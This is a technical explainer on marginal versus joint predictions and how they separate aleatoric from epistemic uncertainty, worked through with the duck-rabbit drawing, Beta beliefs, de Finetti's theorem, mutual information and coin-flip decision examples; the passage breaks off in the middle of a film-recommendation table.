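# Marginal and Joint Predictions: How to Tell Whether More Data Would Reduce a Model's Uncertainty

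## Why one 50/50 prediction can mean two different things

A marginal prediction is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels of one input, taken alone. A joint prediction gives probabilities to combinations of labels, such as the labels that two people would choose for the same picture. Most classifiers, the machine-learning systems that sort inputs into classes, produce only marginal predictions, which are enough for many purposes but don't show whether more data would make a model less uncertain. A model may give two labels equal probability because people disagree about the input, or because it was trained on too little data to learn which label people use. More data would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case, but the marginal prediction is the same in both.

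The duck-rabbit, a drawing that looks like a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, is a simple example of the problem. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical neural network trained on drawings, each labeled by a randomly chosen person who had to answer "rabbit" or "duck". Given a new drawing, the network outputs 0.5 for each label.

If the new drawing is plainly a rabbit, the network outputs 0.5 because it has not yet learned the answer that nearly everyone would give. If the new drawing is the duck-rabbit, 0.5 may be exactly right, because half of all people may say "rabbit". But it may also come from a badly trained network that would output 0.5 for almost any drawing. A person who sees only the two numbers cannot tell which kind of drawing the network received.

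The network is trained to estimate the label rate, written θ, which is the true but unknown probability that a random person gives this drawing a certain label. *probly* (2026), an account of uncertainty-aware machine learning, likewise describes classifiers as approximations to an assumed true probability for each input. This probability is assumed because nobody observes a label rate directly. We can only estimate it by asking many people about the same drawing.

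Wiseman and Watt (2025), in *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, showed the duck-rabbit to 300 people recruited online and asked what each had seen first. Of these, 213 said a duck, 85 said a rabbit and 2 said neither. Excluding the 2 who said neither, the estimated label rate for "duck" is about 0.71, so the even split is a simplification. The rate also depends on who answers and when. Wiseman and Watt cite a Swiss study in which people tended to see a rabbit around Easter and a duck in October.

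The two sources of uncertainty are called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) remains even for someone who knows the label rate. If the rate is 0.5, the next person's answer is still a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is uncertainty about what the label rate is, and further information could reduce it. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two and what "reduce" should cover. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists several competing definitions.

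### Two labels for the same drawing

The ambiguity goes away when the network has to predict two answers instead of one. Suppose two randomly chosen people look at the same drawing, and neither hears the other's answer. Four pairs of answers are possible, and a joint prediction gives each pair a probability.

If a network has learned that people are evenly split, it gives the first person a probability of one half of saying "rabbit". It gives the second person the same probability, whatever the first person says. Each of the four possible pairs of answers therefore has a probability of one quarter.

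| People are evenly split | Second says "rabbit" | Second says "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| **First says "rabbit"** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **First says "duck"** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Another network might assign a 50% probability to everyone calling this drawing a rabbit and 50% to everyone calling it a duck. The two people agree either way, so the network assigns all the probability to the two pairs of matching answers.

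| Everyone agrees, answer not yet learned | Second says "rabbit" | Second says "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| **First says "rabbit"** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **First says "duck"** | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding up a row gives the marginal prediction for the first person, and adding up a column gives the one for the second. The "rabbit" row comes to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for an evenly split public and 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for the answer that the network has not learned. Every other row and column also comes to 0.5, so querying each network about one person at a time would give identical numbers.

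The networks part ways once the first answer is in. The prediction for the second label, given the first, is the conditional prediction, and Bayes' rule obtains it from the joint prediction:

P(second says "rabbit", given that the first did) = P(both say "rabbit") ÷ P(first says "rabbit")

If the public is evenly split, the probability that the second person says "rabbit" after the first has said it is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. The first answer doesn't change the prediction, and a thousand more wouldn't either, because the network has already learned the label rate and the rest is chance. For the unlearned answer, the probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so after one "rabbit" the network predicts "rabbit" for everybody else. If the first person had said "duck", the probability of "rabbit" from the second would have stayed at 0.5 for the split public and dropped to 0 for the unlearned answer. A joint prediction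 can therefore show whether more data would help, because it already includes the effect of the next piece of data on the model's predictions.

One person's answer can help predict another's, even though the two never spoke, because it is evidence about the label rate, which governs both answers. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a coin in *Evaluating Probabilistic Inference in Deep Learning*. One observer believes the coin is fair. Another is sure that it always lands the same way, but thinks all heads and all tails are equally likely. Both give 0.5 for the next toss, and both accept that the tosses are independent for anyone who knows the coin's true bias. But for the second observer, who does not know the bias, the first toss determines all the later ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that independence depends partly on what the observer knows, so data that look independent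 to someone who knows how they arise may not look independent to someone still learning. If data did look independent to a learner, earlier data could never improve the learner's later predictions.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric even when the prediction is not 50/50. Suppose a network had learned everything it could about the people in Wiseman and Watt's study. It would predict "duck" with probability 0.71, and after being given one participant's answer it would still predict 0.71 for the next. The test is whether the prediction changes after the network is given an answer, and it works the same way for predictions far from 0.5.

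Both tables are extremes, and most real predictions lie between them. The zeros are too strict for real data because a few people will call even a clear rabbit a duck, if only by pressing the wrong button. The tables also describe the network's information, which may be a poor guide to the drawing. If everyone calls the drawing a rabbit, the true probability of two "duck" answers is 0, but a network that has not learned this gives it 0.5. A network can also represent its uncertainty incorrectly and produce the table of certain agreement for a drawing on which people are split. A joint prediction can express the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, but one has to check against pairs of real labels whether a particular model expresses it correctly.

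### Why an ordinary classifier cannot show the difference

An ordinary classifier takes in one drawing and returns one probability distribution. With two labels, that distribution has only one free number, because the probabilities of "duck" and "rabbit" must add up to 1. The tables need a second number, which is how often two people would agree. When both marginal predictions are 0.5, two people would agree half the time if the public is split, and always if there is one answer that the model hasn't learned. The classifier's output can't include this second number.

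Better training on the same task would not let a single prediction distinguish uncertainty about how people answer from a known even split. The best single prediction is 0.5 both for a network that gives "everyone says rabbit" and "everyone says duck" equal probability and for one that has correctly learned that people split evenly. Even a perfect reasoner would give the same output in both cases if it were restricted to one distribution per drawing.

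*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains the limit in terms of hypotheses. Training an ordinary classifier selects one hypothesis about how inputs lead to labels, which in a neural network means one setting of its weights, and that hypothesis gives one distribution for each input. Other hypotheses may fit the training data just as well, including some under which the drawing is a rabbit and some under which it is a duck, but the classifier's output doesn't show this. On this view, the output can express only aleatoric uncertainty, even though a particular 0.5 may still be caused by a shortage of data.

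Computing another statistic from the same output does not help either. A common choice is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability and is highest when all labels are equally likely. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) tests entropy on a simulated problem with three classes, where the true label probabilities are known at every point. The paper scores the true aleatoric uncertainty from 0, when the input fully determines the label, to 1, when all three labels are equally likely. The score is 0.994 at a point equally far from the centres of all three classes, and 0 at another point, far out along a path where the data do not constrain the model. The model's prediction has maximum entropy at both points. Distinguishing them requires a further quantity, which in this experiment is small where plentiful data show mixed labels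 and large where the data do not constrain the model.

Generative models, which produce answers instead of picking from a list of classes, have the same problem as image classifiers. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models' predicted probabilities mix the natural variation between acceptable responses with the model's uncertainty about the process that produces them. This makes it harder to catch a model before it gives a made-up answer.

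One way to tell the two apart is to train several models, together called an ensemble, for the same task and compare the outputs of these members. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, contrasts two cases. In one, every member gives all classes about equal probability, like doctors who each say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis. In the other, every member is certain, but they are evenly split over which class is correct. For the drawing, half the members would output 1 for "rabbit" and half would output 1 for "duck". The average is 0.5 in both cases, so reporting only the average loses the information needed to distinguish them.

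### What happens when one multiplies the marginals

Someone who has only an ordinary classifier can estimate the probability of two labels together by making a marginal prediction for each label and multiplying them, as Osband and colleagues note. For the drawing, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in every cell, which is the table for an evenly split public.

Multiplying probabilities is correct for independent events, and two people's answers are independent once the label rate is known. Multiplying therefore treats the network's 0.5 as the known label rate. People can make this assumption unintentionally, and the result doesn't show that they made it. The standard way of scoring a classifier involves the same step, because it adds the logarithms of the probabilities the classifier gave to the correct labels, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

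If everyone says "rabbit" but the network has not learned this, the multiplied table gives half of the total probability to pairs of people who disagree, even though such pairs never occur. Applying Bayes' rule to this table gives a probability of 0.5 for a second "rabbit" after the first, and multiplying in the same way for further answers still gives 0.5 after ten or a hundred of them. A network that has learned nothing about this drawing would therefore look as if more labels could not improve its prediction. Anyone deciding where to collect more labels would skip the drawing where a single label would have helped most.

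### What Osband and colleagues used the example for

Osband, Wen and their co-authors worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and published the final version of their paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), the same group's benchmark for joint predictions, also includes the pair of tables, for one coin known to be fair and another that always lands on the same unknown side.

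*Epistemic Neural Networks* uses the drawing to motivate a kind of network that takes a second input, called an index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The output of this epistemic neural network can vary with the index even for the same drawing. If every index value leads to 0.5 for each label, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the joint prediction has 0.25 in each cell. If half the index values lead the network to predict "rabbit" with certainty and the other half "duck", the uncertainty is epistemic and the joint prediction puts all its probability on matching answers. An ensemble also fits the definition, with the index selecting which member makes the prediction. Researchers can therefore use the definition to compare very different methods by their joint predictions. DeepMind also released a software library for building and training these networks.

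Osband and colleagues propose the epinet, a small network attached to an existing one so that the combined output varies with the index. They tested it on synthetic data, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs and on problems that require a series of decisions. They report that an ordinary network with an epinet outperformed ensembles with hundreds of members and needed far less computation.

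Several members of the group have since applied the idea to language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) studies training from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A 50/50 prediction can again mean either that people are divided or that the reward model has not learned what they prefer, and asking them is more informative in the second case. The system uses an epistemic neural network to represent this uncertainty and to help select which pairs of responses to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional method that had used 200,000. Not all of that gain comes from the epistemic network, because the system also updates its models continually as choices arrive and adjusts the training signal. The choices came from a simulator that was based on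 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and had learned from real human feedback.

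## Calculating and reading the conditional prediction

Getting a conditional prediction out of a joint prediction takes only addition and division. The two tables for the duck-rabbit are extreme cases, so suppose that a network produces this joint prediction for a new drawing instead:

| | Second says "rabbit" | Second says "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| **First says "rabbit"** | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| **First says "duck"** | 0.15 | 0.15 |

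The calculation has four steps:

1. Write out the joint prediction and check that its cells add up to 1. Here, 0.55 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.
2. Add up each row to get the marginal prediction for the first person. "Rabbit" gets 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.7, and "duck" gets 0.3. The columns give the same numbers for the second person.
3. Divide each cell by the total of its row to get the conditional predictions. If the first person says "rabbit", the probability that the second does too is 0.55 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.79. If the first person says "duck", the probability of "rabbit" from the second is 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5.
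4. Compare the conditional predictions with the marginal one. One "rabbit" raises the probability of another from 0.7 to 0.79, and one "duck" lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5.

The prediction moves, but not all the way to 1 or 0, so this network's 0.7 contains both kinds of uncertainty.

The two cells in which people disagree should also hold the same number. The order of two randomly chosen people is arbitrary, so "rabbit" then "duck" should be as probable as "duck" then "rabbit". Johnson and colleagues note that a calibrated model of pairs has this symmetry. If a model lacks it, the formulas below hold only approximately.

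### From the shift to the variance of the label rate

The size of the shift has an exact meaning. Let θ be the label rate for "rabbit". The network's uncertainty about θ is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, which we call its belief about θ. Let m be the mean of this distribution and Var(θ) its variance, the average squared distance between θ and m.

For anyone who knew θ, the probability that two people both say "rabbit" would be θ × θ, because their answers are independent at a fixed label rate. The network has to average over the possible values of θ. Its marginal prediction is the average of θ, which is m, and its probability for two "rabbits" is the average of θ². The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

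P(both say "rabbit") = m² + Var(θ)

Dividing by the marginal prediction m gives the conditional prediction, with the vertical bar standing for "given that the first person said":

P(rabbit | rabbit) = m + Var(θ)/m

If the first person says "duck", the joint probability to start from is the average of (1 − θ)θ, which is m − m² − Var(θ). Dividing by 1 − m gives:

P(rabbit | duck) = m − Var(θ)/(1 − m)

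Multiplying the marginals would have given only m² for two "rabbits". The joint probability of two labels minus the product of their marginal probabilities is called the pair covariance, and by the derivation it equals Var(θ). In the table above it is 0.55 − 0.49 = 0.06. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is about 0.24, so the network's estimate of the label rate is 0.7, give or take 0.24. This estimate is imprecise, and a few more labels would narrow it considerably.

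The formula can also be rearranged to give the variance. Var(θ) equals m × (P(rabbit | rabbit) − m), so someone with access to the model can calculate it from two probabilities. Johnson and colleagues define this quantity for any response that a model might give, including a whole sentence. One first gets the model's probability for the response, then gets it again after including the same response in the prompt as somebody else's answer. This avoids writing out the full joint table, which would be impractical for sentences.

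In a trained model, the variance can reflect real differences between inputs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a calibrated model that predicts heads with probability 0.5 because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Suppose the coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time and appear equally often. Two tosses of the same coin both come up heads with probability (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41. The conditional prediction should be 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82, and the variance 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. One could check these numbers by tossing many such coins twice each.

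### Beliefs between the two extremes

If every label rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for a network, the rate has a uniform distribution with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The probability of two "rabbits" is then 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and dividing by 1/2 gives a conditional prediction of 2/3. A single "rabbit" answer moves the prediction from 0.5 to about 0.67, a third of the way to certainty.

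Statisticians often describe beliefs about a rate with a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). It is convenient here because of how it changes with data. When a new label arrives, Bayes' rule adds 1 to a for a "rabbit" or 1 to b for a "duck". The conditional predictions are therefore:

P(rabbit | rabbit) = (a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

P(rabbit | duck) = a/(a + b + 1)

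The uniform belief is Beta(1, 1), and the formulas give 2/3 and 1/3. Starting from that belief and seeing 49 "rabbits" and 49 "ducks" gives Beta(50, 50). The marginal prediction is still 0.5, but one more "rabbit" moves it only to 51/101, or about 0.505. The variance formula gives the same answer, since Var(θ) is 1/404, or about 0.0025, and 0.5 + 0.0025/0.5 = 0.505.

All four of the beliefs below have a marginal prediction of 0.5:

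| Belief about θ | Var(θ) | Both say "rabbit" | "Rabbit" after a "rabbit" | "Rabbit" after a "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.0025 | 0.252 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Uniform | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A network with the Beta(50, 50) belief has nearly finished learning about this drawing, so its prediction barely changes. Rounded to two decimal places, the probability of two "rabbits" is the same as under a known even split. A model's probabilities must be quite accurate to tell such beliefs apart, because an error of half a percentage point in the conditional prediction would hide the difference.

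For drawings with different marginal predictions, the raw variance is a poor basis for comparison, because the largest possible variance is m(1 − m), which shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1. Subtracting one conditional prediction from the other gives a better measure:

P(rabbit | rabbit) − P(rabbit | duck) = Var(θ) ÷ (m(1 − m))

This is the correlation between the two labels. It runs from 0, when the network is certain of the label rate, to 1, when the network is certain that everyone agrees but uncertain which label they agree on. For the table at the start of this section, it is 0.79 − 0.5, or about 0.29. If the belief about the label rate is a Beta(a, b) distribution, the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), regardless of the distribution's mean.

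### Why an average conditional prediction shows nothing

The conditional predictions have to be read one at a time, because their weighted average is the marginal prediction. In the opening example, the first person says "rabbit" with probability 0.7, which leads to a prediction of 0.786, and "duck" with probability 0.3, which leads to a prediction of 0.5. The average is 0.7 × 0.786 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as the marginal prediction.

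The changes average to zero for every joint prediction. A "rabbit" adds Var(θ)/m with probability m, and a "duck" subtracts Var(θ)/(1 − m) with probability 1 − m, so the two contributions cancel. If a network's joint prediction implied that the next answer would raise its prediction on average, its present prediction would already be too low. Mathematicians call a sequence of predictions with this property a martingale.

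Because the shifts cancel, averaging the conditional predictions can hide the effect of a label. Suppose someone samples many first labels from a model, computes the prediction for the second label each time, and averages the results. Apart from sampling error, the average will equal the marginal prediction for every drawing, even one where a single label would settle whether it shows a rabbit or a duck. To find out whether labels would change the prediction, one has to keep the results for "rabbit" and "duck" separate, or average the absolute sizes of the shifts.

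The size of the shift also depends on which label one tries. Under a Beta(9, 1) belief, the marginal prediction for "rabbit" is 0.9. Another "rabbit" raises it only to 10/11, or 0.91, whereas a "duck" lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82, a shift nine times as large. The shift after "rabbit" is small partly because a prediction of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1. Anyone who tests a confident model only with its most probable label will therefore see a small shift and may wrongly conclude that the model has little left to learn.

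### De Finetti's theorem and exchangeable labels

The calculation so far assumes that a label rate exists, although nobody ever observes one. De Finetti's theorem makes that assumption much easier to accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published it around 1930, and *La prévision* (De Finetti, 1937) presented it together with his view of probability as personal judgement.

The theorem concerns exchangeable sequences, whose probability does not change when their items are reordered. If a network treats labels for one drawing as exchangeable, then "rabbit, rabbit, duck" has the same probability as "duck, rabbit, rabbit" or any other order. Only the number of each label matters. Suppose that this holds for a sequence of two kinds of label that could go on forever. De Finetti proved that there is then a probability distribution over θ such that, for any sequence with r "rabbits"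 and d "ducks":

P(sequence) = the average of θ^r × (1 − θ)^d over that distribution

This is the same calculation one would do if an unknown θ existed and each person's answer were an independent draw from it. So someone who judges only that order is irrelevant is committed to predictions of this form, even if they don't believe that drawings have label rates. For two-class classification, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) identifies θ with the long-run frequency of a class, so θ is at least something one could measure more and more closely by collecting labels.

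The theorem extends to sequences of inputs with their labels, where the unknown quantity is the function from inputs to labels. Osband and colleagues use this to explain why their epistemic neural networks treat that function as the unknown quantity, regardless of which weights produce it. A Bayesian neural network instead treats the weights as the unknown quantity and maintains a probability distribution over them.

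Exchangeability is a judgement that can be wrong. Labels for the duck-rabbit would not be exchangeable if researchers collected some at Easter and others in October, and the answers changed with the season. A label's position in the sequence would then help predict it, and no single θ would describe the whole sequence.

Exchangeability also does not prove that a fixed label rate caused the labels. Pólya's urn starts with one red and one blue marble. At each step, you draw a marble at random and return it with another of the same colour. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. After a red draw, the urn holds two red marbles and one blue, so the next is red with probability 2/3. The uniform belief gives the same predictions at every draw, but the urn has no fixed rate at the outset, because each draw changes the probabilities for the next. People who copy earlier answers could produce labels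 with the same probabilities, so a positive pair covariance means that one label helps predict another but does not establish the reason.

A negative covariance between two identical labels is more informative. Under the theorem, this covariance is the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. (The covariance of "rabbit" with "duck" is −Var(θ), so a negative value is normal for two different labels.) Suppose a joint prediction gives probability 0.5 to "rabbit, duck" and 0.5 to "duck, rabbit". This pair is exchangeable because reordering the labels doesn't change the probabilities. Both marginal predictions are 0.5, but two "rabbits" have probability 0, so the covariance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. No belief about θ could produce this. The sequence also couldn't continue to a third person, because three people cannot all disagree with one another when there are only two labels.

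Sampling from a small group without asking anyone twice has the same effect, but weaker. Of the 298 people in Wiseman and Watt's study who chose an animal, 213 saw a duck first. Someone who knew these totals and drew two of these people at random would give the first person a probability of 213/298 of having seen a duck. If that person had, the probability for the second would be 212/297, which is about 0.001 lower. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that such discrepancies become negligible in large populations. For k labels of c possible kinds from a population of n people, the distance between the predictions and the nearest set that an unknown θ could produce is at most 2ck/n, which is 8/n for two labels of two kinds.

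If a model's covariance for two identical labels is clearly negative, either the model is flawed or its training pairs were not independent draws. For example, an editor might have chosen one annotator from each side of a dispute for every item. The model would then correctly learn that the two annotators tend to disagree, but its joint prediction would not be a useful measure of its uncertainty over the label rate.

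### Longer runs of labels

The difference between two joint predictions grows quickly with the number of labels. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents that predict the tosses of a coin. One agent is certain that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The other assigns probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both predict tails with probability 1/3 on any single toss.

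The agent with the known rate gives a run of τ tails a probability of 1/3^τ, multiplying by 1/3 for each tail. The other agent gives the run a probability of 1/3 whatever its length, because after one tail it is certain that the rest will be tails.

Less extreme beliefs fall in between. Suppose a third agent has a Beta(1, 2) belief about the rate of tails, which also gives a marginal prediction of 1/3. The probability of a run of tails is the product of the successive conditional predictions, each conditioned on the earlier tosses. For this agent, those predictions are 1/3, 2/4, 3/5, 4/6 and so on.

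| Number of tails in a row | Known rate | Beta(1, 2) belief | All heads or all tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.015 | 0.333 |

After ten tails, the agent with the Beta belief assigns a probability of 11/13, or about 0.85, to another tail. The agent with the known rate still assigns it 1/3.

Long runs can also recover the full belief about θ from the predictions alone, whereas a single pair fixes only the belief's mean and variance. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) treats uncertainty about a quantity such as θ as uncertainty about missing observations, since anyone who had seen the whole population would know θ exactly. *Variational predictive resampling* (2026) traces this view back to de Finetti and sets out a procedure for using it. The procedure samples a label from the model's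 prediction, updates the prediction as if the label were real, and repeats these two steps many times. The fraction of "rabbits" in a long simulated run is one draw of θ, and repeating the run produces a distribution of draws.

The four beliefs with a marginal prediction of 0.5 would produce different shares of "rabbits" in the long run. With a known even split, every run would end close to half "rabbits". Runs from the Beta(50, 50) belief would mostly end between 0.4 and 0.6, those from the uniform belief would be equally likely to end anywhere from 0 to 1, and those from the last belief would consist entirely of one label. The mathematician Joseph Doob showed that if the predictions come from Bayes' rule, the distribution of these long-run shares is the ordinary Bayesian one. *Martingale posterior distributions* extends the method to predictions that do not come from a stated prior belief.

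Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, apply this view to people's answers to questions. Writing down a distribution over everything a student might know would be hard, so they train a language model to predict each student's next answer from the earlier ones. They assume the order of the earlier answers doesn't matter, so they shuffle the questions in each training record. The system then simulates future answers and uses them to choose the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. It outperformed the comparison methods in twenty questions, opinion polling and student assessment.

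### How much one label tells about another

Mutual information is the usual measure for choosing the best question. It is the amount by which knowing one quantity, such as the answer to a question, reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Changes in the conditional predictions cancel out when averaged, but mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

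For two labels, one can calculate it directly from the joint table. Take each cell, divide its probability by the product of the two marginal probabilities, take the logarithm to base 2, multiply by the cell's probability, and add up the results. Under the uniform belief, the two matching cells each hold 1/3, the two others each hold 1/6, and every product of marginals is 1/4. The sum is:

2 × 1/3 × log₂(4/3) + 2 × 1/6 × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.08 bits

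One label therefore removes only about 8% of the one bit of uncertainty about the next label, but it provides more information about θ. If θ were known, the remaining uncertainty about a label would average about 0.72 bits under the uniform belief, so learning θ would remove about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so a label also provides about 0.28 bits of information about θ.

The information between two labels can never exceed the information between one label and θ. To prove this, consider how much the first label tells about the second label and θ together, and add it up in two different orders. Start with θ. The first label provides some information about it, and then nothing more about the second label, because the labels are independent for anyone who knows θ. The total is therefore I(first label; θ), where I stands for mutual information. Starting with the second label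 instead gives the same total as a sum of two terms:

I(first label; θ) = I(first label; second label) + I(first label; θ | second label)

The last term is the information the first label adds about θ when the second is already known. Mutual information is never negative, so the information between the labels is at most I(first label; θ). The two are equal only if the first label adds no information about θ once the second is known.

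| Belief about θ | Bits between two labels | Bits between one label and θ |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.00007 | 0.007 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is largest in relative terms when the network has nearly finished learning. Under the Beta(50, 50) belief, a label provides about a hundred times more information about θ than about the next label, because one further label is a very noisy measurement of θ. A longer run of labels measures θ more precisely. Under the uniform belief, a label provides 0.08 bits about the next label, 0.13 bits about the next two together and 0.22 bits about the next ten. This information approaches 0.28 bits as the run grows, because an endless run of labels would reveal θ.

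Active learning, in which a system chooses which inputs people should label, uses both quantities. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a common score, BALD, with its own score, EPIG. BALD measures the information between a label and the model's parameters. EPIG measures the information between that label and the label of another input that the system will have to predict. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) had already used the same kind of decomposition to show that a label cannot give more information about a set of test labels than it gives about the parameters.

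When the inputs differ, the gap can be unlimited. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a model of smooth curves whose user cares only about predictions for inputs between 0 and 1. As they add observations ever further from that range and from one another, the information about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information about the curve between 0 and 1 falls to zero. Labels for the same drawing are a much more favourable case because they all depend on the same θ.

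### The model's forecast of its own learning

A conditional prediction is the model's own forecast of how one more label would change its prediction. Every number above therefore depends on the model's beliefs and can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes the reduction in uncertainty that real data would bring from a model's estimate of that reduction. The two can differ because the model simulates the new labels from its own beliefs, whereas real labels come from people. They can also differ because the calculation assumes that the model will update by Bayes' rule, but a neural network retrained on the new label may change by more or less than the rule requires. Both errors are likely to grow with the number of simulated labels.

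The same paper measures the error in simple models that update exactly by Bayes' rule and are certain to converge on the truth eventually. The researchers gave the models between 1 and 1,000 observations and used the mutual information between a label and the parameters to estimate how much unlimited further data would reduce uncertainty. They then compared this estimate with the actual reduction. The estimates could be far off after few observations but improved as the data accumulated. This is a problem when deciding where to collect labels, because the estimate is least reliable for the inputs about which the model has learned least.

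More data can even make a model more uncertain. Suppose the model again has a Beta(9, 1) belief, which gives a marginal prediction of 0.9 for "rabbit", but people are in fact evenly split. The uncertainty in the prediction is about 0.47 bits, and the model forecasts that one more label will reduce it slightly, on average. As real labels come in, the prediction will instead move towards 0.5 and the uncertainty will rise towards 1 bit. The model's predictions will be better by then, but its forecast that uncertainty would fall will have been wrong.

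A belief can also be too firm. Suppose 95% of people call a drawing a rabbit, but a designer gives a network the Beta(50, 50) belief without any data to support it. The conditional prediction of 0.505 suggests that there is almost nothing to learn. Ten people in a row will say "rabbit" about 60% of the time, but the network gives this a probability of about 1 in 680. Even after seeing ten such answers, it predicts "rabbit" with a probability of only 0.55.

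## When a decision depends on the joint prediction

Joint predictions take more work than marginal ones, and many decisions don't need them. Suppose someone has to label a new drawing "rabbit" or "duck" and earns a point if the next person to see it uses the same word. The chance of earning the point is the marginal probability of the chosen label. If that is 0.7 for "rabbit", "rabbit" is the better choice, whether the other 0.3 comes from disagreement among people or from a lack of data.

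Even a decision about many labels may need only marginal predictions. If someone files a thousand drawings under the same rule, the expected number filed correctly is the sum of each drawing's marginal probability of being filed correctly. This is true however strongly the labels depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The joint prediction matters only if they care how far the total might fall short of the expected number, since errors that tend to occur together make very low totals more likely.

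A joint prediction is needed when the payoff depends on a combination of labels and can't be split into a separate payoff for each, or when an early label can change a later choice. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) gives a similar rule for evaluating models, which is to use marginal log loss if the model will stay fixed after training and joint log loss if it will update as labels arrive.

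### Two coins and repeated flips

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues describe a player who wants as many heads as possible and can flip either of two coins each time. The player knows that one coin is fair and that the other always lands on the same side, but considers heads and tails equally likely to be that side. The marginal prediction for the next flip is therefore a 0.5 probability of heads for both coins.

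The best policy is to flip the second coin first. If it lands heads, the player keeps flipping it and gets heads every time. If it lands tails, the player switches to the fair coin for the remaining flips. Over n flips, this gives n heads with probability one half and an average of (n − 1)/2 heads otherwise, so the expected number is (3n − 1)/4. A player who uses the same coin for every flip expects n/2 heads with either coin.

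| Number of flips | Expected heads from one coin throughout | Expected heads from the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 74.75 |

With a single flip, the player gains nothing from learning about a coin, because there is no later choice to improve. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of coins and points out that a player who predicts only one flip ahead has to choose between them at random. A player who multiplies marginals will also treat a first tail as bad luck and see no reason to switch coins.

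For less extreme beliefs, the value of the experiment equals the pair covariance, Var(θ), where θ is now the second coin's probability of heads and has a mean of 0.5. Over two flips, trying this coin first helps only if it lands heads, which has probability 0.5. The player then flips it again, with a probability of heads of 0.5 + Var(θ)/0.5 instead of the fair coin's 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.5 × Var(θ)/0.5 = Var(θ). This gain is 0.25 heads for the coin that always lands the same way, 0.083 for a uniform belief and 0.0025 for a Beta(50, 50) belief.

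Trying a coin first can be the better choice even when its marginal prediction is much worse. Suppose the player gives "all heads" a probability p of less than 1/2. Flipping that coin first is better than staying with the fair one whenever p is greater than 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.09 for ten flips. A player who always chose the coin with the highest marginal prediction would never flip it.

Ignoring the joint prediction wastes more turns as the number of options grows. Wen and colleagues extend the example to K options, of which K − 1 are fair coins and one either always gives a reward or never does. Someone with the joint prediction can test the unusual option on the first turn, while someone with only marginal predictions can't tell which option it is and needs, on average, a number of turns proportional to K to find the best one.

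### Recommending two films

The payoff can also depend on several labels at once, with no chance to learn between them. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two of four films to a new viewer and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. Viewers are of two equally common types, and the service doesn't know which type the new viewer is.

| Probability of enjoying | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
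|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Viewer of type 1** | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
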